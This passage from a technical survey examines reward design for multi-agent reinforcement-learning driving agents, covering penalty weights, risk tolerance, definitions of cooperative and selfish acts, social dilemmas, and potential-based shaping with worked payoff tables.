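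These amounts are still small compared with the bonus for parking. Backing away for 20 steps reduces the reward by 0.045, so a car that has to back away in order to park should still do so. The reversing weight would have to be more than a hundred times larger before giving up became the better choice. A large enough penalty has much the same effect as removing reverse gear, which Sharif and Marijan did, and it can prolong a stand-off when cars meet head-on.

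Tanner did not test different reversing penalties, so their effect in the car park is unknown. The trained cars mostly drove forwards at full speed and seldom mixed forward and reverse movements as human drivers do when they park. The reversing penalty may have contributed, but another likely reason is that the simulator counts a car as parked once it comes within a set distance of its space, which leaves little need for fine adjustment.

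*MADRaS* (Santara, Rudra and colleagues, 2020) penalises a car for turning to face the wrong way, not for using reverse gear. The simulator builds on TORCS, an open-source racing game, and lets several cars learn on the same track. Turning round and colliding each carry a penalty of −1, which the reward multiplies by 10, and either event ends the episode. No useful manoeuvre on a racing circuit requires a car to face backwards, so the rule does not hinder a good driver. In a car park, where a free space may be behind the car, the same rule would prevent ordinary driving.

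### A limit on the reward for speed

The cars in MADRaS also receive a progress reward at every step:

min(1, distance covered / target distance per step)

The reward increases with speed up to the target and then stays at 1. Santara and colleagues added this cap so that a car could not earn more by racing and crashing than by finishing.

Without a cap on the speed reward, a car can earn more by speeding and crashing than by holding the target speed. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a car earns 1 per step at the target speed and 2 per step at twice that speed. A car that holds the target speed indefinitely earns a discounted total of 100. A car that drives twice as fast, crashes after 75 steps and loses 10 still earns about 101. With the reward capped at 1 per step, the same drive earns about 48.

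Santara and colleagues do not report a run without the cap, so its benefit is untested. In their experiments with a target of 100 km/h, average speeds stayed below 105 km/h, which is consistent with the cap working. The cars still had a small incentive to exceed the target, because they could also earn an uncapped bonus for average speed, though only after completing a full lap.

Even without an incentive to speed, the cars did not always learn to finish. On the hardest track, a car trained from scratch averaged 101.9 km/h, covered 18% of a lap and never completed one. Cars that practised first on an easier track covered 54% to 57% of a lap at about the same speed, and finished in 27% or 45.8% of attempts, depending on the practice track. The reward and the total amount of training were the same. Driving farther at the same speed earns more progress reward, so the car trained from scratch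 had missed a better policy, and this was another training failure.

The weight on smoothness also varied with the task. The MADRaS penalty depends on abrupt changes in the car's angle to the road, so following a bend smoothly incurs no penalty. In most experiments its weight was 5 or more, but Santara and colleagues used 1 when a car had to weave past traffic on a road 5 metres wide. They do not explain the choice, though a higher weight would have penalised each swerve more heavily. The car overtook all the others without a collision in 98.1% of tests with four traffic cars and 95.5% with five.

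In a final experiment, two learning cars had to pass through a gap wide enough for only one. Their reward had no term for giving way, yet both got through in 83.3% of 100 tests. Each car could observe the other's last action. Waiting reduced a car's reward by at most 1 per step in lost progress, while a collision reduced it by 10 and took away any reward the car could have earned afterwards. Letting the other car go first could therefore increase a car's total reward without any further incentive.

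### Eight checks for a driving reward

A designer can find many of these faults before training by calculating the reward for different drives. Knox and colleagues proposed eight such checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. The set included every such paper they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began. They arbitrarily chose 10 of the papers for closer study.

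| Check | Sign of trouble | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour with no assurance that the best policies stay the same | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of outcomes | A clearly worse drive earns more | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving beats staying parked at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained cars repeat bad behaviour that the reward favours | A racing car that keeps to the centre of the track |
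| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty alongside repair costs |
| Tuning by trial | The designer adjusts the reward until the learner does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending rule or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

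Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. The other four are warnings.

Deciding which papers use reward shaping takes some judgement, because driving has no agreed task reward. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 papers used shaping and thought two more were arguable. Some of the rewards encouraged overtaking, and others penalised changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead. All of these can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the 13 papers were studied closely, and none of them separated its shaping terms from its task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

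Knox and colleagues checked whether rewards rank outcomes correctly by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking place. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. The original CARLA reward, for example, gives about 501 for the crash and 0 for staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The returns are undiscounted estimates based on the paper's stated assumptions about speed and route length.

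Under all nine rewards, a successful drive earns more than a crash, so this result does not mean that the cars would learn to crash. A car that can complete the route safely should do so. The wrong order matters when a car cannot, because the reward then favours setting out on a drive that will end in a collision.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The test for risk tolerance finds the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If G is the return of each outcome, this chance is

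p = (G_parked − G_crash)/(G_success − G_crash)

This is the earlier threshold for trying to park, with the penalty for driving time included. The number of successful drives per crash is p/(1 − p). Adding 0.5 for the half-drive that ends in the crash, then multiplying by the route length, gives the distance per crash.

For the intersection reward in the first table, the returns are −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying parked and 0.8 for success. This makes p about 0.835, or roughly five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this reward driving is worthwhile if the car covers more than 0.11 km per crash. The crowd-driving reward is the most cautious of the nine, at 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for it, which omits the part that depends on speed. The full formula gives about −2,342 and agrees with the published result.)

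Knox and colleagues compared these distances with crash rates for American drivers. Even the most cautious reward would favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover police-reported collisions on all kinds of road, while the crowd task takes place on a map 40 metres across and full of hazards. Still, road conditions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

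The threshold does not predict how often a trained car will crash. By the same calculation, Tanner's PPO reward favours driving even with one crash for every 1.2 drives, yet the trained cars crashed in only about one episode in 50 at best. Each crash avoided raised the return, so training rewarded the cars for becoming much safer than the threshold required. The threshold matters more in practice in conditions such as a severe storm, where skill cannot remove the danger and a sensible driver might stay at home.

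A stricter threshold makes learning harder. For Tanner's reward to favour driving only when the car completes at least 1,000 drives per crash, the crash penalty would have to be about 1,185 instead of 1. A car that parked successfully in 98% of attempts and crashed in the rest would then earn more reward by never moving, and a beginner would have even less reason to practise. This is the main argument for a low crash penalty, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

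They answer that the task reward should reflect the risk people would accept, and that the designer should help the learner by other means. One is to start with a policy that can already drive fairly well. Another is to begin training with a small crash penalty and gradually raise it to its true value by the end. They did not test either method on the rewards they reviewed.

### Tuning weights by trial

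Designers usually choose a set of weights, train a car, watch what it does and adjust. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. This approach is reasonable because nobody can foresee every consequence of a composite reward. Tanner discovered the limit on the progress term only after cars had learned needlessly long routes. Knox and colleagues suggest that tuning may explain why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the papers, because designers would have noticed and removed them.

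Knox and colleagues object that weights tuned through trial runs become fitted to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. The final run is often longer than the trials, which gives the car more time to find faults in the reward that the designer never saw. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues knew of no research that had measured these effects, so it is unclear how much harm they do.

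They consider two kinds of tuning acceptable. A designer may freely adjust shaping terms that are separate from the task reward, and may change the task reward itself if the car's behaviour reveals something about what people want from a drive. Raising the smoothness weight because passengers feel sick is an example of the second kind. Lowering the crash penalty because the car will not move is acceptable only if the designer declares it as temporary shaping.

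Good records make tuning easier to check. MADRaS stores the reward terms, their weights and the rules for ending an episode in a single file, and Santara and colleagues suggest saving a copy with each training run. This would fix much of the incomplete reporting that Knox and colleagues found, but it wouldn't stop researchers from fitting weights to one setting.

A more ambitious alternative is to measure every outcome in money, so that the weights come from evidence about what people will pay. Knox and colleagues point out that some of the figures already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million when weighing small risks. Other outcomes, even progress, are harder to price. A service that always drops passengers halfway makes as much progress on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but few passengers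 would consider them equal.

When several cars learn together, a designer may also fit the reward weights to the number of learners. Someone who tuned Tanner's reward with a single car would have seen the car halt and might have concluded that the crash penalty was too high, even though the same weights would have needed almost no change with two cars.

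## What counts as selfish or cooperative behaviour

A car that waits for another may be helping it, protecting itself or failing to move. These behaviours can look the same from outside, so a definition of cooperation has to compare the outcomes for each car. Outcomes are measured here by task return, the return calculated from the task reward alone.

- An act is cooperative if it lowers the acting car's task return and raises the other cars' task returns by more in total.
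- An act is selfish if it raises the acting car's task return and lowers the others' by more in total.

Both definitions compare an act with an alternative. Suppose the designer counts time as part of the task, at Tanner's rate of 0.001 per step. Car A can wait 10 steps while car B leaves an aisle, or go first and delay B by 30 steps. Waiting adds 0.01 to A's time penalty and spares B 0.03, so waiting is cooperative and going first is selfish, each compared with the other. If going first would delay B by only 5 steps, neither label applies, because waiting would add more to A's penalty than it spared B.

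The comparison covers the rest of the episode and holds the other cars' policies fixed, though their actions may change in response. It also averages over random outcomes, because a risky move is still risky when it happens to end well.

An independent learner trained only on its task reward can learn selfish acts, but it has no incentive to cooperate in this sense, because a cooperative act lowers its own return. If cooperative acts appear in training, either a shaping term rewards them, the reward includes other cars' returns, or the car has not found its best policy.

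### Motives, manners and conventions

The definitions leave out motive. One car may stop because of a penalty for failing to give way and another because of a crash penalty, but both stops save the passing car the same amount of time. The reason still matters for predicting how a car will behave if the designer changes the reward, since the first car may no longer wait once the give-way penalty is removed.

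How polite a car's driving looks is also a poor guide to whether it is cooperative. A car that brakes early and leaves a large gap looks considerate but may be delaying a queue behind it, while a brisk merge can look rude without delaying anyone. The labels also don't account for legal priority, so a car on a main road may count as selfish for not stopping to let out a long queue from a side road, although no traffic law requires it to stop.

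If everyone else drives on the left, a car that follows this convention protects itself as well as the cars it meets, so it sacrifices nothing. Obeying a priority rule also involves no sacrifice when the other car is certain to go. When a car could safely push in ahead, obeying the rule may delay it, so a single act of obedience can be cooperative. Every car may still gain from the rule over many journeys, because each will sometimes have priority.

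### A payoff table for merging

Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, study a car, C1, that is approaching a stopped vehicle in its lane. C1 can change lane or decelerate. A second car, C2, is driving in the lane C1 wants to enter, and can continue or give way. In their experiments the payoffs, with C1's first, are:

| | C2 gives way | C2 continues |
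|---|---|---|
| C1 changes lane | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| C1 decelerates | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

If both go, they crash, and if both hold back, neither achieves its goal. Geary and Gouk first present the example with minus infinity in place of each −1. Both versions penalise a stalemate as heavily as a crash, which is hard to justify for real traffic, but a milder penalty for the stalemate would not change the equilibria.

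The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, C1 changes lane and C2 gives way; in the other, C1 decelerates and C2 continues. If C1 is going to change lane regardless, giving way raises C2's payoff from −1 to 0 and C1's from −1 to 1. In that case C2 sacrifices nothing by giving way, so the act is not cooperative.

Now suppose C1 changes lane only if C2 leaves a gap. If C2 gives way, the outcome changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). C2 loses 1 and C1 gains 1, so giving way falls just short of the definition of cooperative behaviour. For real cars, the answer depends on how long the delays are. If stopping would delay C1 by 20 seconds and slowing down would delay C2 by only 3, giving way would be cooperative.

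The table also doesn't determine which car should go first. Geary and Gouk describe a common planning method in which one car (the leader) chooses first and the other (the follower) responds. The cars crash if both plan as leaders and hold back if both plan as followers.

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) simulated such disagreements in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, with C1 now able to merge ahead of C2 or behind it. Each car planned 4 seconds ahead based on an assumption about which car was leading, and neither car learned. The times below are measured until both cars had finished, and any failed run, including a collision, scored the maximum of 10 seconds.

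| C1 | C2 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Merges behind | Continues | 4.87 s |
| Merges ahead | Gives way | 6.25 s |
| Merges ahead | Continues | 9.89 s |
| Merges behind | Gives way | 10.0 s |

Whichever car went first, the cars were far quicker when they agreed on the order than in either kind of disagreement. C2's giving way can't be called cooperative based on these figures, because they combine the two cars' times. The 6.25-second figure may also include runs with collisions, which could occur when C2 started ahead and C1 tried to merge in front of it.

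### Hard cases

Two cars can both yield without either one cooperating, as in the stalemate. If C1 decelerates whatever C2 does, C2 lowers its own payoff from 1 to −1 and C1's from 0 to −1 by giving way. The same is true of C1 if C2 gives way whatever C1 does. Geary and Gouk point out that two cars that each care only about the other's payoff end up in this stalemate.

A car that yields to avoid its own crash penalty is harder to classify. With Tanner's PPO weights, crashing instead of parking lowers a car's return by about 2, while waiting 10 steps lowers it by 0.01. Waiting therefore raises the car's own expected return whenever continuing carries a crash risk above 0.5%. At a 5% risk, the car protects itself by waiting, and the other car benefits too. At 0.1%, waiting lowers the car's own expected return by about 0.008. If the wait also saves the other car 15 steps of delay, that car gains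 about 0.017, which makes the stop cooperative.

*CoPark* (2026) trains parking cars by self-play, in which copies of the policy being trained control the other cars. Its reward has no term for yielding or queuing. The cars affect one another's rewards only through general safety terms and the events that end an episode, so self-protection is a likely source of any yielding, though it may not be the only one. The method also guides each car along a precomputed plan, and when another car poses a threat, it weakens the plan's influence on speed but not on steering. This makes slowing down easier to learn without directly rewarding a car for letting another go first.

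A car that is boxed in has no alternative to waiting, so its wait is neither selfish nor cooperative. Tanner's halted cars did have alternatives. Standing still lowered each car's return by more than 1 compared with parking, and slightly lighter traffic is unlikely to have raised the others' returns by that much. A halted car that blocks an aisle lowers everyone's return.

Tanner counts a car as selfish if it heads for a space without declaring it, because its goal is hidden from the other cars. Under the outcome definition, this is selfish only if the car gains something by hiding its goal, such as a nearer space, and the others lose more than that through wasted driving. If no other car is trying to park there, hiding the goal does no harm. Avoiding the 0.05 deduction for changing a declared goal doesn't count as a gain, because that deduction is a shaping term.

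### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, agents would do better if they all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define one for two players with four payoffs. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect, meaning that they refuse to cooperate. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. The game is a social dilemma if:

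- R > P, so both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection;
- R > S, so cooperating together is better than cooperating alone;
- 2R > T + S, so joint cooperation is better than taking turns to exploit each other;
- T > R or P > S (or both).

Leibo and colleagues call the motive for defecting greed when T > R and fear when P > S. A prisoner's dilemma has both.

The merging table isn't a social dilemma, because two cars that yield get −1 each, the same as two cars that press on. A congested junction can be one. Suppose two cars can each keep the junction clear or enter before their exit is free. Both receive 3 if they keep it clear and 1 if they both enter. A car that enters alone receives 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other car does, entering raises a car's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so it is selfish under the definition above. If both enter, each gets 1 instead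 of the 3 it would have received had both kept the junction clear.

Driving decisions take many steps, and a single movement is often weak evidence of the policy behind it. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. A sequential social dilemma is a multi-step game in which the returns of cooperative and defecting policies satisfy the conditions above.

### Apples, wolves and rewards

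In the game Gathering, two agents that learn independently each get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no reward. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

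The rate of firing is only a rough measure of harm because it includes shots that miss. Leibo and colleagues also matched policies trained in harsh and plentiful conditions against each other and calculated R, P, S and T from their rewards. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Designers can produce aggressive agents without rewarding aggression. Here, a reward for collecting apples was enough, because removing a rival left more of them.

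Agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily, probably because removing a rival brings a benefit only later. In a car park, a higher discount factor might likewise give a car more reason to obstruct a rival now to get a space later, though it also made Tanner's cars crash less.

The second game, Wolfpack, rewards both wolves if they are close together when one catches the prey. Larger rewards for joint captures, and a larger area in which the second wolf also earned the reward, led the wolves to hunt together more. Some wolves found each other before the hunt, while others found the prey and waited for a partner. Waiting is not necessarily a sacrifice, because the waiting wolf can also earn more from a joint capture than from catching the prey alone.

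Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to aim at a rival in Gathering and to coordinate a hunt in Wolfpack. Payoffs alone therefore don't predict which behaviour an agent will learn.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a faster set of these games and uses Schelling diagrams to check that each is a dilemma. The diagrams show how the payoffs for cooperating and for defecting change with the number of others who cooperate, which extends the check beyond two players. An earlier suite, Melting Pot, tests how agents behave with partners they did not meet in training. Neither is a driving benchmark, but both address weaknesses in claims about cooperation based on one pair of agents trained together.

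### From competition to cooperation in Pong

In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) trained two independent learners to play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Missing the ball always earned −1, but they varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from +1, the usual competitive game, to −1, which penalised both players equally whenever the ball went out.

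At ρ = −1, the agents learned long rallies. They sometimes moved to the top edge, where random movements could push a paddle in only one direction, and passed the ball straight across. Both players had identical rewards, so keeping the ball in play helped both equally. This is cooperation in the everyday sense, but not under the definition above, which requires an act that lowers the actor's own reward.

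The schemes in between can be social dilemmas. In a simplified version of the game, two players who try to keep the ball in play can do so indefinitely, an attacker always beats a player who doesn't attack, and two attackers are equally likely to score. The payoffs for a single point are then R = 0, T = ρ, S = −1 and P = (ρ − 1)/2. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When ρ is above −1 and no higher than 0, attacking a cooperative player is no more rewarding than cooperating, but P is still greater than S, so a player may attack for fear of losing the point. At ρ = −1, P equals S, which removes that reason to attack too.

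The results broadly fit this pattern. Shots off the walls, which Tampuu and colleagues take as a sign of aggressive play, stayed frequent when ρ was zero or positive and tended to become less frequent when it was negative. Rallies lengthened abruptly only at ρ = −0.75. The text prints 0.75, but a figure caption and the surrounding argument point to the negative value. Small changes in the reward may therefore not change behaviour until they make a different policy both worthwhile and learnable. The averages come from ten games per reward scheme, so they reflect variation between games more than between training runs.

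The cooperative scheme also had an unwanted result. The player who had just scored had to serve, but whenever ρ was zero or below, the agents avoided serving because no positive reward was available and they could not do better than leave the ball out of play. Random actions restarted play after about 400 steps on average.

### Recording what the designer wanted

Tampuu and colleagues wrote that they wanted the agents to keep the ball in play for as long as possible. The agents' refusal to serve was therefore unintended, and it was a loophole because it earned more reward than playing. Without the stated aim, an observer could just as well call the refusal a sensible way to avoid losing points.

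A behaviour can be intended even when the reward has no term for it. *CoPark* has no reward for yielding, yet it lists "reactive yielding" as part of its method. Leibo and colleagues set out to observe what their agents would learn, so it would be wrong to call the beam attacks unintended. Whoever designs a driving reward needs to write down, before training, which outcomes count, how to weigh one car's delay against another's, and which car should go first when both cannot. Otherwise, the designer can easily decide after seeing the cars drive that any good behaviour was intended and any bad behaviour was not.

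The designer should then measure cooperation by task outcomes, because shaping terms can make an act look beneficial when it helps nobody. Suppose a car waits 20 steps for a neighbour that turns off elsewhere. It loses 0.02 in time but avoids a give-way penalty of 0.05, so its shaped return rises by 0.03 although no car parks sooner. Doubling the penalty raises the apparent gain to 0.08 without any change in the driving. (Correct potential-based shaping doesn't distort the comparison.)

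In a simulator, a researcher can test an act's effects by restarting from the same state, making the car take the alternative action and letting every car's policy continue unchanged. Repeating this many times gives the average change in each car's chance of parking, chance of crashing and journey time. Each car's results need to stay separate because a higher total can hide the fact that one car always waits for the others.

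## How one car's penalties conflict with another's

A car creates a negative externality when its action causes a loss to others that its own reward does not count. The time, reversing and smoothness terms can each give a car a reason to do this.

The time term is the simplest case. At Tanner's rate of 0.001 per step, suppose a car saves 5 steps by cutting across a queue of four cars, each of which loses 3 steps. The car gains 0.005 and the queue loses 0.012 in total, so the move is selfish as defined earlier. Changing the time weight doesn't remove the incentive, because it scales the car's gain and the queue's loss by the same factor.

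The reversing term may penalise one car for a manoeuvre that benefits another. Under Tanner's PPO weights, a car that backs up for 10 steps to let another out of an aisle, then drives forward for 10, loses 0.02 in time penalties and 0.005 in reversing penalties, while its progress rewards cancel out. If this saves the other car 40 steps, that car gains 0.04, but an independent learner has no incentive to back up.

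A smoothness term applied to each car separately can reward a car for making others do the turning. Suppose car A can move over early, turning by 2 units, or hold its line and make an oncoming car swerve by 10 units. At Tanner's rate of 0.00025 per unit, A avoids a penalty of 0.0005 by holding its line, and the other car receives a penalty of 0.0025. If the designer also penalises sudden changes of speed, a car beside a slip road has a similar incentive to keep a steady speed and let the merging car brake.

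Crashes between two learning cars are a partial exception, since both receive the penalty. Each still counts only its own share of the damage.

### Two cars on a narrow road

Penalties that make sense for each car can leave every car worse off. Suppose two cars meet on a road too narrow for them to pass. Each has a passing place behind it that takes 10 steps to reach in reverse. A car can back into its passing place, let the other through and return, or wait for the other car to do so. Each car receives a reward of 10 for getting through, a penalty of 0.02 for every step, and a further penalty of 0.1 for every step in reverse. These numbers are invented for illustration, and rewards are not discounted.

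If one car reverses and the other waits, the reversing car spends 10 steps going back and 10 returning. It loses 0.4 in time and 1.0 in reversing penalties, which leaves 8.6. The other car waits for 10 steps and receives 9.8. If both reverse, assume that each loses 10 more steps before they get past each other, which leaves 8.4. If both wait, the stand-off lasts until the episode ends after 500 steps, and each receives −10. With A's payoff first, the game is:

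| | B reverses | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A reverses | 8.4, 8.4 | 8.6, 9.8 |
| A waits | 9.8, 8.6 | −10, −10 |

There are two Nash equilibria in which one car reverses and the other waits. Each car's reward is only 1.2 higher if it is the one that waits, but if both wait, each gets 18.6 less than if it had reversed while the other waited.

There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both cars choose at random with the same probabilities. Let q be the probability that the other car reverses. The expected payoffs are:

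- Reversing: 8.4q + 8.6(1 − q) = 8.6 − 0.2q
- Waiting: 9.8q − 10(1 − q) = 19.8q − 10

The two are equal when 20q = 18.6, so q = 0.93. Both cars then wait with probability 0.07 × 0.07, so about 0.5% of meetings end in a stand-off.

For a reversing penalty of c per step, the same calculation gives q = 0.98 − 0.5c. The last column below includes the reward for getting through and the time penalty, but not the reversing penalty.

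| Reversing penalty per step | Chance that a car reverses | Stand-offs | Average task return per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 9.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.5% | 9.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 7% | 8.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 27% | 4.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 59% | −2.00 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 100% | −10.00 |

If the penalty for reversing is above 1.96, a car that reverses while the other waits earns less than −10, so waiting is better whatever the other car does. A designer who tuned the reward on an empty road might never notice the problem, because a lone car with a clear road has no need to reverse, so a penalty of 2.0 would not lower its reward.

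Part of the problem is an external cost. With a reversing penalty of 2.5, a car that reverses while the other waits receives −15.4, which is 5.4 worse than a stand-off, but the other car gains 19.8. Even if the penalty reflects a real loss, such as a passenger's discomfort, the two cars together would gain 14.4, but neither car's return includes that total.

The reversing and time penalties also interact. With the reversing penalty at 1.0, doubling the time penalty to 0.04 raises a car's chance of reversing from 0.48 to 0.64 and cuts stand-offs from 27% to 13%, because a stand-off then reduces each car's reward by 20. But a higher time penalty would also give cars more reason to take risks elsewhere, so raising it is a poor substitute for fixing the reversing penalty.

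*Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) describes driving in a narrow lane as a social dilemma. The game above doesn't meet Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, because two cars that both reverse do worse than a pair in which only one does. The cars mainly need to choose different actions, and each is penalised less when the other is the one to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a program to adjust how far ahead a car's planner looks as other road users change their behaviour. They report better results than a common alternative, in simulation and on a real vehicle.

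### Why identical cars can get stuck

The random equilibrium is worse for the pair than the two in which only one car reverses, but it matters because independent learners often share a single policy. If two such cars meet head-on and have mirror-image views, the network receives the same input for both and gives both the same probability of reversing, so it can make one reverse and the other wait only by chance.

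Training on each car's own return pushes this shared probability towards the symmetric equilibrium, which is 93% when the reversing penalty is 0.1. When cars reverse less often than that, reversing earns more on average than waiting, so training makes it more common. The opposite happens when they reverse more often.

Perfect symmetry is an extreme case. One car may be closer to its passing place or may have reached the narrow stretch first, and a policy that can observe this difference can learn to use it to decide which car reverses. The game also gives each car only one decision, whereas a real policy chooses again at every step, so a stand-off may end when one car happens to move.

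Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained cars in a similar setting, a street narrowed by parked vehicles with no rule about who goes first. Christoph Killing, who led the work, told the engineering magazine Tech Briefs that if safety were the only goal, both cars would pull over. The researchers therefore added a penalty for running out of time, smaller than the one for crashing at speed. The same policy drove both cars, but the simulator gave each its own setting for how readily it yielded and randomly varied the timing of their decisions, differences that would help break a tie.

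The best policy got the cars through in more than 99% of runs at its most favourable setting. Two cars with very accommodating settings tended to hesitate, while two uncooperative cars made manoeuvres that Killing thought passengers would dislike. The cars could not reverse, and he suggested that letting them might help them recover when stuck.

### Shaping that keeps the equilibria

Potential-based shaping can guide cars without changing the equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended the single-car theorem to games with any number of players. Each car receives the usual shaping reward, based on a potential that can differ between cars but must be zero in final states.

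Every Nash equilibrium of the game with this shaping is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and the reverse holds too.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that potential-based shaping can neither create nor remove an equilibrium. If the policies of all the other cars are fixed, the remaining car's shaping rewards cancel as they would if it drove alone, and change the return of all its policies by the same amount. Its best response to the other cars therefore stays the same. The result holds whether the designer shapes the reward of one car or of all of them.

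Lu and colleagues also proved a converse that Devlin and Kudenko did not prove. If a shaping term is not potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria.

Ordinary time and reversing penalties are not potential-based. If a car reverses for 10 steps and returns while the other car stays put, the state is the same as before, so undiscounted potential-based rewards would add up to zero. In the narrow-road game, the penalties for this manoeuvre add up to −1.4. Raising the reversing penalty moves the symmetric equilibrium, and raising it above 1.96 removes the two equilibria in which one car backs up for the other.

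Shaping with a potential based on distance would not change the game. If the earlier reward of 0.05 per unit gained is measured towards the far end of the road, a car that backs up 10 units loses 0.5 and regains it when it returns. If the potential is also zero at the end of every episode, including one that ends in a stand-off, the total shaping reward is the same for all four outcomes, so the cars would still reverse with probability 0.93.

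Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the equilibria of whatever task reward the designer chooses. If the designer treats a reversing penalty of 2.0 as part of the task, a stand-off is the only equilibrium, so shaping preserves it.

### Which equilibrium the cars learn

When a game has several equilibria, potential-based shaping can still change which one the cars reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one, after which both agents pick action a or b. They receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ. A comparable choice in driving would be between a slow road and a shortcut on which both cars must keep to the same side.

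The agents used Q-learning, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents ended up choosing matching actions 72% of the time. A potential that gave a high score to the state reached by matching raised this to 100%, while one that gave a high score to the state reached by mismatching lowered it to 0%. With the misleading potential, the agents settled on the safe option, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. They did so in about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents, so faster learning did not mean a better result.

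Devlin and Kudenko also tried bonuses that were not potential-based, including one of 30 for reaching the state where the agents' actions differ. This raised the reward for mismatching from −10 to 20, while matching earned 10. The agents learned to mismatch, which was not an equilibrium of the original game.

The potential affects the outcome because it changes what the agents try early in training. As in the single-agent case, potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as changing its initial estimates. With several learners, those estimates also affect what the other agents experience, and early habits can reinforce one another. In the narrow-road game, a potential that scores a car highly for being in its passing place might lead the cars to discover sooner that reversing helps. A badly chosen potential could make a poor equilibrium more likely, even though the theorem still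 holds.

### Shaping rewards learned from data

Recent methods try to avoid hand-written shaping. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model trained on images and text to supply the potential in a football simulator. The potential measures how closely a picture of the match fits a written description, such as one of cooperative attacking play. The paper reports a higher win rate and proves that the shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. The same approach might let a designer describe orderly traffic in words, but results in football are weak evidence that the potential would be useful at a junction.

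In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) train a neural network to produce a new reward at every step. The network learns from pairs of short recordings of an agent's behaviour to give a higher total to the one that earned more of the original reward. The agents then train on the network's output alone. Abboud and Gal prove that the equilibria stay the same if, for each agent, the new reward ranks every possible sequence of events in the same order as the old one. The proof assumes that neither the environment nor, in effect, the other agents behave randomly.

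The narrow-road game shows why this assumption matters. A car ranks its four outcomes in the same order whether the reversing penalty is 0.1 or 1.0. Waiting while the other car reverses is best, and a stand-off is worst. Yet in the symmetric equilibrium, cars reverse 93% of the time with the 0.1 penalty and 48% of the time with the 1.0 penalty. A car that can't predict the other's choice has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another, and a ranking leaves that out. The trained network also only approximates the original ranking, so even the narrower guarantee does not strictly cover it.

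Abboud and Gal tested the method on agents that repeatedly navigated to new goals on a 20 × 20 grid, with obstacles on 30% of it. The original reward was 0.01 for each waypoint reached on a planned route, given every 20 steps. With 16 independent PPO learners, agents using the method collected about 65% more of this reward than agents with potential-based shaping, which collected only 8% more than agents without any shaping. The potential was a simple grid distance, which is a crude guide on a map with so many obstacles. When the original reward arrived at every step, the method had no advantage.

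Collecting more reward did not mean reaching more goals. In the same setting, the 16 agents together reached about one goal every two episodes. Making them explore more raised this to about eight goals per episode, though results varied widely. Abboud and Gal found that agents could move back and forth and collect the waypoint reward about half the time. An agent with a clear route could have earned more by following it, so the back-and-forth movement looks like a training failure, at least where other agents were not in the way. On 50 new maps, the agents trained with more exploration had about a third fewer collisions than agents trained with potential-based shaping or no shaping.

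### Paying each car for the difference it makes

Since potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones, a designer who wants cars to count external costs has to change what each car maximises. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe rewards that an agent can increase only by improving the result for the whole system. One version, now known as the difference reward, is

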